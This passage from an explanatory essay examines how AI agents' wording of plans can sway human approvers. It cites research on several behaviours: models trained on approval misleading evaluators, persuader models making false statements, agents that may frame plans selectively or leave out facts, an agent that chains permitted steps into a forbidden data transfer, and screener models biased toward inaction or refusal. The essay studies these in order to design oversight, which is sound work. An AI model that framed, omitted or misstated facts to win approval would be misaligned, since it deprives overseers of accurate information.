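Without cards, every gap was larger than the 22 to 26 points typical of people. Two cards reduced the gap in all six models, but the gap grew again for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini when they could read more cards.

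The cards may have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models reasons to choose the safe option under either wording. The prompt format was also different when there were no cards. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths, which closely resembles the published disease problem and may have been in their training data. Lengthening a plan is therefore not a dependable way to reduce framing effects, especially when the agent submitting it for approval chooses what to add.

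A screener's choice can also stay the same while its stated probability changes. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that gives other software a choice and a probability for each option. In the disease problem, Jev chose the sure option every time in gain wording and 97% of the time in loss wording, but the probability it gave that option fell 34 points, from about 95% to about 61%. If a company's software accepted any choice with a probability above 80% and sent the rest to a manager, the wording would determine whether a manager reviewed the case. In an edited version of the problem, the probability moved 11 points in the opposite direction, so the company couldn't correct for the wording by adding a fixed number of points.

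Many of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer among the strongest available. Newer reasoning models may be better screeners, but a company that checks thousands of actions a day may prefer a small, fast model because it costs less.

### Models that prefer to do nothing

A screener may also reject the example plan because moving the databases counts as acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models had a stronger omission bias in moral dilemmas than a sample of 285 Americans. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, this bias toward "no" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points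 in four models, compared with 4.6 points in people. Such a model could answer "no" both to "Should we move the databases?" and to "Should we leave them where they are?"

The four models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Llama 3.1 showed both biases after its developers trained it as a chatbot, but not before. The researchers did not test whether the models' answers influenced anyone.

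*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In the first version of a dilemma about an injured deer, for example, a friend will put the deer down only if told to, and in the second the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that chooses not to intervene in either version lets the deer live in the first and die in the second, so its answers reflect a bias toward inaction rather than a judgment about whether to put the deer down.

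The rate of such answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. The average was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample. The larger model had the lower rate in all three model families they compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake in 23% of the dilemmas, stepping in both times, so a low rate of omission bias doesn't prove that a model is unaffected by the framing.

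Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, though they also chose to step in both times more often. Asking for a tentative answer and then an argument against it increased omission bias, perhaps because the models defended their first answer. A company could have its screener write down a standard, such as losing the fewest databases over a year, before giving a verdict. It could also ask the screener whether to "approve the move" and whether to "stop the move", and send the plan to a person if the answers conflict.

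### Summaries that change the tone

A manager may read only a model's summary of a long plan. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and very few summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. The summaries also resembled the beginning of the text more than the middle or the end, which would favor a proposer who puts the benefits first.

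The published version of the study covered more models and found a change in 26.5% of cases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the study's test of the effect on readers, in which seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. They said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes in tone, so the 32-point gap reflects the effect of badly distorted summaries rather than typical ones.

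Summaries don't always make things sound better. In the first version of the study, the most common change to product reviews was from positive to neutral. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation about AI summaries of hotel reviews, instead reports that the tone improved, most of all for low-rated hotels and those with few reviews. Tone is also only a rough guide to gain and loss framing, because a summary of the example plan could keep a neutral tone and still leave out the 50 databases that the company would lose by staying.

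### Training on approval

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If training rewarded an agent whenever someone approved its plan, the agent could learn to write persuasive descriptions even if no one intended it. Suppose people approve 70% of plans when the description mentions only the databases saved, and 60% of the same plans when it also gives both loss rates. Training would reinforce the first kind of description, although the plans are no better. A reward based on how many databases survived the year would not favor either description.

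In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on reading questions and programming problems, rewarding answers that people were likely to approve. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but after it, evaluators who had only a few minutes to check the answers accepted more of the wrong ones.

Later work on persuasion fits this result. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that training with rewards for persuasion made even small models significantly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Further training and instructions increased persuasiveness far more than model size did, according to a summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). About 81% of the models' claims were accurate,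 but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

A model that is trying to persuade may make false statements as well as use favorable framing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models arguing for an assigned answer made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. Human and AI persuaders almost never misled people without also saying something false. A company that checks only for selective wording could therefore miss false statements.

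The models in the persuasion experiments had a position to argue for, and those in the summary experiments described other people's texts. Neither set of experiments measured whether AI planners choose favorable frames for their own plans, or how much approval rises when they do. A company could study the first question by counting how often an agent's plans give a success rate without the failure rate, or leave out what would happen if the plan were refused. For the second, it could randomly show managers either the agent's wording or a complete version of the same plan, and compare approval rates.

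## What readers infer from a proposer's choice of words

"980 databases will be safe" and "20 databases will be lost" describe the same outcome, but a manager who knows that an agent wrote the plan may be able to infer from its choice of wording what it expected or whether it favors the plan. A manager who responds to the wording for this reason could be reasoning well, even though the response violates description invariance.

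### Half full and half empty

The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that speakers leak information through the frames they choose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, developed the argument, which has three premises:

- Speakers choose a frame partly according to their reference point or their opinion of what they are describing.
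- Listeners are sensitive to this habit, even if they could not explain it.
- The speaker's reference point or opinion is relevant to the listener's decision.

If all three hold, "98% succeed" and "2% fail" are logically equivalent but not information-equivalent, because a listener can draw different conclusions from each. Sher and McKenzie argue that rationality requires the same response only to information-equivalent descriptions.

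When describing an outcome, people tend to name whatever is more plentiful than they expected. McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. According to a 2018 blog post, Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?*, 88% called the cup half full if it had been empty before, but only 31% did if it had been full. *Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes a similar experiment in which participants rolled a loaded die six times and reported the result. When black came up three times, 83% reported the number of black rolls if only one side was black, compared with 36% if five sides were.

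Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) found that the habit was weaker when they repeated the glass test with 200 people in Japan, in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* 40% said "half full" if the glass had been empty, and 21% if it had been full. Fewer than half of those who followed the pattern gave the earlier water level as their reason. In another experiment, participants first saw a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass. The picture affected their wording, but nobody who followed the pattern mentioned it, so speakers can reveal a reference point without meaning to.

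A proposer's choice of words reveals their opinions. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people read about either a brilliant or a hopeless research team and then described it to a supervisor. Both teams had the same record, but people were more likely to give the brilliant team's success rate and the hopeless team's failure rate. In another experiment, people read complete descriptions of the two programs in the disease problem, said which they preferred, and then described both to a committee. Among those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

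Listeners seem to draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full, although they didn't realize the experiment was about the wording.

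Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are enough to change a judgment. Some students read that a basketball player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and rated his value to a team. His average rating was 4.9 out of 10 after "made" and 3.4 after "missed". Other students read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores. Their average estimate was 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed". The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student, who read both the made and missed percentages and rated the player. His average rating was 5.5 with estimates from the "made" group and 4.5 with estimates from the "missed" group. This effect was half the size of the original wording effect in standard deviations (0.40 against 0.81), but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

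If readers use the wording to guess what is typical, people who already know what is typical should respond to it less. In a second experiment with 364 people, the predicted gap between "made 60%" and "missed 40%" of free throws was 2.3 points for people who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz and 0.6 points for people who got every question right. Knowledge of basketball made no difference to ratings of a medical treatment. An experienced database administrator may therefore be less influenced by how a loss rate is worded if they know the usual rate for such moves, but general expertise may not help. Leong and colleagues suggest that physicians respond to framing in experiments partly because the descriptions give them too little context to apply what they know.

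### A speaker who wants approval

The argument works best for a speaker who has no stake in the answer. An agent that wants approval may write "980 safe" whether the plan is good or bad, and then the words carry little information. How much they carry depends on how often the proposer would use them in each case. Suppose a manager thinks a plan is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. If the proposer writes "980 safe" with probability a when the plan is better than usual, and with probability b when it is worse, Bayes' rule gives:

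P(better than usual | "980 safe") = a / (a + b)

The table applies this to speakers who choose their words as people did in the two glass experiments, and to an imagined agent that nearly always uses the favorable wording.

| Proposer | Writes "980 safe" (better plan, worse plan) | Chance the plan is better, after "980 safe" | Chance the plan is better, after "20 lost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like McKenzie and Nelson's speakers | 88%, 31% | 74% | 15% |
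| Like the Japanese speakers | 40%, 21% | 66% | 43% |
| Wants approval | 95%, 90% | 51% | 33% |

A manager who reads the agent's words as if they came from a candid colleague will be 74% confident that the plan is better than usual, when the wording justifies only 51%. This inference works well in ordinary conversation, but here it misleads people, especially those who trust the proposer most. An agent facing a suspicious manager would gain almost nothing from writing "980 safe", but it could not safely switch to "20 lost", which would still count against the plan.

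Even a proposer with no stake in the decision might write "98% will survive". *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) suggests that people prefer to name the larger part of a whole, which here is the 98%. The wording could also come from a template, in which case the manager can learn nothing from it about the agent's view.

Speakers adjust their wording when they want to persuade, but they don't always choose the more persuasive wording. Sher and McKenzie asked some participants to persuade a listener to choose the sure program in the disease problem, and others to argue for the gamble. Those arguing for the sure program were more likely to describe both programs in lives saved, the wording that favors it. But in 2009, Marc van Buiten and Gideon Keren found that speakers tended to prefer gain wording even when they wanted the listener to choose the gamble, which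 loss wording favors. They attributed this to speakers comparing the two wordings, while a listener hears only one. A model trained on approvals might avoid that mistake.

### Whether this makes framing effects rational

The three premises could justify a framing effect only when the reader's response is about as large as the information warrants. The experiments mostly show only that people shift in the right direction. In a typical experiment, the researcher also assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the options. Participants usually don't know this, and responding to the wording may be a sensible habit that fails in the laboratory. The habit would fail for the same reason with an agent that always chooses the favorable frame.

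Leakage also explains some framing effects better than others. In the Geneva drug trial, readers saw the rates for both drugs, so they didn't need to guess how the new one compared with the old. They still rated the new drug higher when the results were given as deaths, although a reader who inferred the writer's opinion from the wording should have taken the focus on deaths as a bad sign.

Something like prospect theory's reference point can affect risky choices even when there is no speaker whose wording could leak information. In 2002 Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The birds took more risk when they expected seven, which was more than any option offered. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, leaves open whether their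 leakage argument extends to risky-choice and goal framing. The evidence for that argument is strongest in attribute framing.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects in a way that does not depend on what a speaker knows. In his book *Frame It Again* (2020) and a 2022 article, he uses the example of Agamemnon, who can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, but prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational because each description brings out reasons that bear on the decision.

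One objection is that Agamemnon must either kill his daughter or spare her, and preferences that change with the description don't settle which he should do. He could list every reason for and against the killing and weigh them together, which would leave him with one preference. Bermúdez thinks some values are too different for a single neutral description to capture, and that people reason well about such conflicts by looking at them through several frames. That seems like good advice on how to deliberate, but it doesn't show that the conflicting preferences are rational once the deliberation is over.

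Another objection is that the two descriptions are emphasis frames, because each calls attention to different reasons. The same could be true of "protecting our customers' data" and "destroying 20 customers' data" in the example plan, and a manager may need to consider both to see what is at stake. "98% will survive" and "2% will be lost" don't differ in that way, since they give the same reasons. Bermúdez's argument therefore supports reading a plan under several descriptions, but it doesn't justify accepting whichever one the agent supplies.

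### What silence should imply

Readers can also draw conclusions from what a proposer leaves out. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can stay silent but can't lie may end up revealing everything if buyers are skeptical enough, a result economists call unraveling.

Suppose agents have loss rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, all equally common, and each can either prove its rate or say nothing. If managers assume that a silent agent has the average rate of 3%, agents with rates of 1% and 2% will disclose them to look better. The remaining silent agents average 4%, so those with 3% will disclose too. That raises the average among the silent to 4.5%, so those with 4% will also disclose. Only agents with 5% have nothing to gain from disclosing, so managers can infer their rate from their silence.

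The argument requires managers to know that the agent knows its own loss rate. If half of all agents don't, a silent agent may have nothing to report. Managers would then infer an average rate of about 3.4% from silence, so agents with rates of 4% and 5% would look better by staying silent. A company could restore the pressure to disclose by keeping records of past moves, so that no agent could plausibly claim not to know its rate. The argument also assumes that managers can verify what an agent reports, since an agent who can lie has no need to stay silent.

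People are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In a 2021 study by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. First players usually revealed high numbers and hid low ones. When they said nothing, the second players guessed too high on average, so first players earned more by hiding low numbers. First players came closer to revealing every number when the second players learned the true number after each round.

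Managers seldom get such feedback, because a plan's omissions may never be discovered. Moviegoers do learn how good a film is, but only after paying. In 2012 Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films that studios had not shown to critics before release, usually a sign of poor quality. These films earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than otherwise similar ones, which suggests that part of the audience did not infer poor quality from the missing reviews.

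The 5% forecast for staying is the agent's best argument, so if the agent leaves it out, a manager might reasonably suspect that the forecast is weak. An agent that omits its own accuracy record gives more cause for suspicion. Yet in the experiments on stated accuracy, people were more willing to follow an AI system when they had no accuracy figure than when they had one.

### Suspicion without discounting

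In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about persuaders' motives and tactics. People don't always use this knowledge. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people who had other things on their minds were less likely to suspect a flattering salesperson, unless the sales motive was obvious. A manager working through a queue of plans may likewise know that agents choose their words but not think of it when judging a plan.

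People can also be swayed by a frame they distrust. In 2007 Keren asked people about two butchers, one who advertised ground beef as 75% lean and one who advertised it as 25% fat. They tended to have more trust in the butcher who mentioned fat, but they preferred to buy from the one who called the beef lean. An agent that reports losses could therefore earn a manager's trust and still get fewer plans approved.

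Training may help people resist misleading appeals. In 2002 Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements featuring genuine experts from those featuring celebrities posing as authorities. The students then found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. The lesson worked best when the researchers first showed students that misleading advertisements had fooled them too.

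Disclosing a conflict of interest is a simpler remedy, but it can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar after hearing a figure from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the person they advised guessed too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised discounted the figure, but not enough, so their estimates were further off than when they didn't know about the incentive. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, or because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning.

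*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested disclosure with an AI adviser. In the online experiment, investors decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given amount, one fund paid more whatever the market did. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose this better fund. Others had to consult an adviser, which the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The table shows how many of these investors then chose the better fund.

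| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with the interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Other participants, paid if their fund was chosen | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisers, paid the same way | 82.2% | 38.4% |

A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of investors who chose well by almost 30 percentage points, and the drop was about as large when investors knew that the bank had a stake. Averaged over both assignments, about 61% of people who consulted the neutral chatbot chose well, slightly fewer than among those who got no advice. Competent investors were also misled. Among those for whom the fund with the lower management fee was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the other fund.

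The disclosure was weak because investors learned that another participant, who played the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. They had reason to check the chatbot's arguments more carefully, but they couldn't tell which way to correct for bias. A manager usually knows that an agent wants approval, which is more useful to know. However, Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots steered people toward sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

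The chatbots could also use any argument for their fund, usually in a single reply, so the experiment measures persuasion in general and can't isolate the effect of framing. The chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions. Investors barely noticed when the advice was worse. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.1 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.8 when it promoted the worse one.

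Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendation itself. A firm could not recommend a product when an equivalent one always pays at least as much, unless it documented a reason specific to the client. A company could apply a similar rule to its agents. If an agent proposed a copying method that would lose 20 databases, and a slower method would lose only 10 at the same cost and with no other drawback, the company could send the plan back before a manager read it.

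## Accountability, required reasons and fuller descriptions

If a company has a rule for sending back plainly inferior plans, the manager still has to decide the harder cases, where each option has some advantage. The company can try to improve those decisions by making the manager explain them to someone, or by changing what the manager reads first.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out that its effects depend on who must answer to whom, for what, and under what rules. Under process accountability, the manager answers for how they reached the decision, such as whether they checked the forecast for staying. Under outcome accountability, the manager answers for how many databases the company lost.

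### When answering to someone helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in the reasoning than in any particular answer, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability virtually always influences decisions but does not always improve them.

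Companies often won't meet these conditions. If the manager's boss has already praised the migration, the manager knows which answer is safe. If the boss asks for reasons only after the databases are gone, the manager will probably look for excuses.

Accountability can also strengthen attachment to the status quo. In a 1994 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people played drug regulators. They tolerated more risk from a drug already on the market than from the same drug awaiting approval, and this difference was larger when they expected to justify their decisions. They were especially reluctant to make a change that would harm some people, even if it would help more people, and tried to postpone such decisions or leave them to someone else. The example plan would harm 20 customers, so having to justify the decision could make a manager even more reluctant to approve it.

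### Judging the reasoning or the result

Laboratory experiments mostly favor process accountability over outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite studies in which process accountability improved the calibration of people's probability judgments and made them less likely to keep investing in failing projects. But participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually know, and can follow the approved procedure without much thought. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect, by offering to interview them about their reasoning while offering some outcome groups only a bonus for good results.

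A longer experiment found the opposite. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. One of the 137 questions was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for following good forecasting practice, and their lead grew over time. The second group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

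Forecasters in a tournament learn whether they were right on many questions, but plan approvals give a company much less evidence for judging its managers. A manager who approves 50 sound plans, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, will probably have to explain at least one failure. If the company counts only the losses that follow an approval, a manager can keep a perfect record by refusing every plan. A company that judges managers by outcomes should therefore also count the databases lost after a refusal.

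### Writing down reasons

Asking people to write down their reasons is a milder form of accountability, because they may never have to answer questions about them. Most tests of whether accountability reduces framing effects have used written reasons, and their results conflict.

In 1991 Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley gave people the disease problem and choices between money gambles. The wording significantly affected choices only when the researchers did not ask for a rationale. In 1994 Kazuhisa Takemura likewise found no framing effect among people who justified their choices. In an experiment with 114 people, reported in *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision*, Takemura found the usual effect when people thought only briefly, but not when they thought for longer.

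Winston Sieck and Frank Yates tested three groups in 1997. One wrote about why its choice was smart before making it, another expected to write about its choice afterward, and a third did neither. With the disease problem, only the first group showed no framing effect. Expecting to explain a choice, which is closer to how companies usually practice accountability, did not help. With a problem about a scholarship, neither task removed the effect.

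In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) ran a broader test with 365 Princeton students and seven problems. Half of the students had to give a brief rationale for each choice. All seven problems produced substantial framing effects, and asking for a rationale did not reduce them. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 68% chose it when they were described as deaths. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking were as susceptible to framing as the others.

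The amount of writing may explain part of the conflict. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, Sieck and Yates made people spend 50 minutes on a problem before choosing, whereas the Princeton students could justify a first impression in a sentence. But Miller and Fagley also asked for a brief rationale and got the opposite result. Their experiment is weak evidence, because they failed to find several well-known framing effects even among people who gave no reasons.

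Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a framing effect. In a 1993 experiment by Takemura, 54% of people who gave reasons chose the gamble under the gain wording and 81% under the loss wording. Takemura did not call this a framing effect, because the majority preferred the gamble both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly object that the change in the share choosing the gamble is what matters. The 27-point gap is as large as the effect usually found when nobody has to give reasons.

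Writing a one-sentence justification is therefore unlikely to protect a manager from being swayed by the agent's wording. Writing a long analysis might, but the evidence for that comes from one problem in one study. More thought can even enlarge the effect, as happened in one experiment with people who expected to answer for their choices. Giving reasons also can't supply a fact that the agent left out, such as the 50 databases that would be lost by staying.

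### Stating both outcomes

In 2001 James Druckman tested a version of the disease problem in which the sure program's description gave both results, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Because this description adds both a second number and a second word, the result doesn't show which one made the difference. DeKay's complete descriptions gave both numbers in a single wording and removed more than half of the gap, so the missing number seems to matter most. An agent should still use both words as well.

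A description that gives both outcomes is not necessarily neutral. People who read both survival and death rates chose cancer treatments much as if they had read survival rates alone. Nobody can say which answer is unbiased, but giving both outcomes at least prevents the agent from changing the answer by choosing which one to report.

Showing people two complete versions of a problem can also reduce framing effects. In a 1999 experiment by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein, people imagined that they needed a drug to survive and had to pair it with one of two others, each of which would shorten their lives. Some read the effects of each drug separately, and others read the total life expectancy for each pair. The two formats led to different choices, but the difference shrank when people saw both before choosing.

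LeBoeuf and Shafir had people answer both versions of each problem. The first version influenced people who enjoyed hard thinking as much as it influenced everyone else, but their two answers were more consistent, apparently because they noticed that the second version was the same problem. Consistency with a first answer is not much use if the wording produced that answer, so a company should show a manager both versions before the manager forms a view.

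### Exercises before a medical choice

Knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff warned people about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well one could have predicted a known result, but they still showed it. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced the bias by having neuropsychologists write down a reason for each possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones.

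*Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment by Mashat that used a similar exercise. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of surgery and radiation before choosing between them, while others read general information about cancer instead. When the figures were cumulative, only the students who had read the general information showed a framing effect.

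Woodhead repeated the test with younger and older adults. The exercise again worked for the younger group, who showed no framing effect after it. Older adults showed the effect with two of the three number formats if they had done the exercise, and with only one if they had not. The exercise therefore failed to protect older adults, though this doesn't prove that it made them more susceptible. Older people who had received or provided care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less likely to show the effect, so familiarity may have helped them more than the exercise did.

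Expert advice is not a reliable substitute either. In a 2001 study by McKee, adding a physician's recommendation did not eliminate the framing effect in younger or older adults.

### What an approval screen shows

An approver can also miss a danger because the relevant facts are scattered across earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send that file. The request seems harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

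The researchers had 80 volunteers review requests like this on one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
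| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed a description of what the action would do, for example send the auditor a file containing raw invoice data. The description was linked to the relevant steps in the log but left out whether the action broke the user's rules.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organizing them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

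Dangerous requests are much rarer at work than in this experiment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve requests at the same rates as in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the last screen would stop about 3 more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more good ones and add nearly five hours of reading. The change would be worthwhile if an unsafe action could destroy a customer's records, but not if the company could easily undo it. People may also read less carefully when nearly every request is safe, so the benefit could be smaller.

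Users could instead write rules before an agent's wording can influence them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this by letting people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. People who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested activity than people who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

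### Explaining and revising a plan

Reviewing a whole plan helps people see how its steps fit together, but a plausible plan can still mislead them. In He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks, involving people in planning and execution did not make their trust match the quality of the results. It also increased their mental effort and made them less confident in their decisions.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with revisions. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. Half of the plans from the language model, GPT-4o, were wrong. People judged 76% of its plans correctly without help and 88% with an explanation. When they could ask the model to rewrite part of the plan, they judged only 69% correctly, yet their average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 without revisions.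 Neither the lower accuracy nor the higher trust with revisions was statistically significant, but the pattern is worrying because the same model wrote the new steps and could repeat its mistakes.

The result for explanations is less encouraging than it looks. Participants misjudged 12% of the plans even though each explanation told them whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. An agent's own explanation would not be guaranteed to be true.

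### Costs, evidence and authorship

| Remedy | Who writes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision to someone | Manager | A reviewer's time, and perhaps more refusals | Mixed, and mostly not about framing |
| A brief written reason | Manager | A minute or two | Conflicting, with no benefit in the broadest test |
| A long analysis before choosing | Manager | Up to an hour | One problem in one study |
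| Listing pros and cons of each option | Manager | Several minutes | Worked for younger adults but not older ones |
| Both outcomes of each option | Agent or company software | Very little | Fairly good, from imagined choices |
| Facts organized by consequence | Software that records the agent's actions | Slower decisions and more good requests refused | One small study of unsafe requests |

Stating both outcomes gives the most benefit for the effort, and the company can automate much of it by putting every probability in a standard form. It is quick enough to use in permission prompts, where an hour of written analysis before each approval would be impractical. For a plan that could lose 20 databases, an hour is little time compared with the possible harm, so a company could reasonably require the analysis even though the evidence for it is limited.

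When a remedy relies on the manager's own writing, the agent can't choose the wording. But the manager can use only the facts they already have, and the agent usually supplies those. The screen in Hossain and colleagues' study avoided this problem because its facts came from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them.

No such record exists for a forecast. Even if the company standardizes the wording and fixes the baseline, someone other than the agent has to check the estimate of 50 losses from staying, preferably before the manager writes reasons that depend on it.
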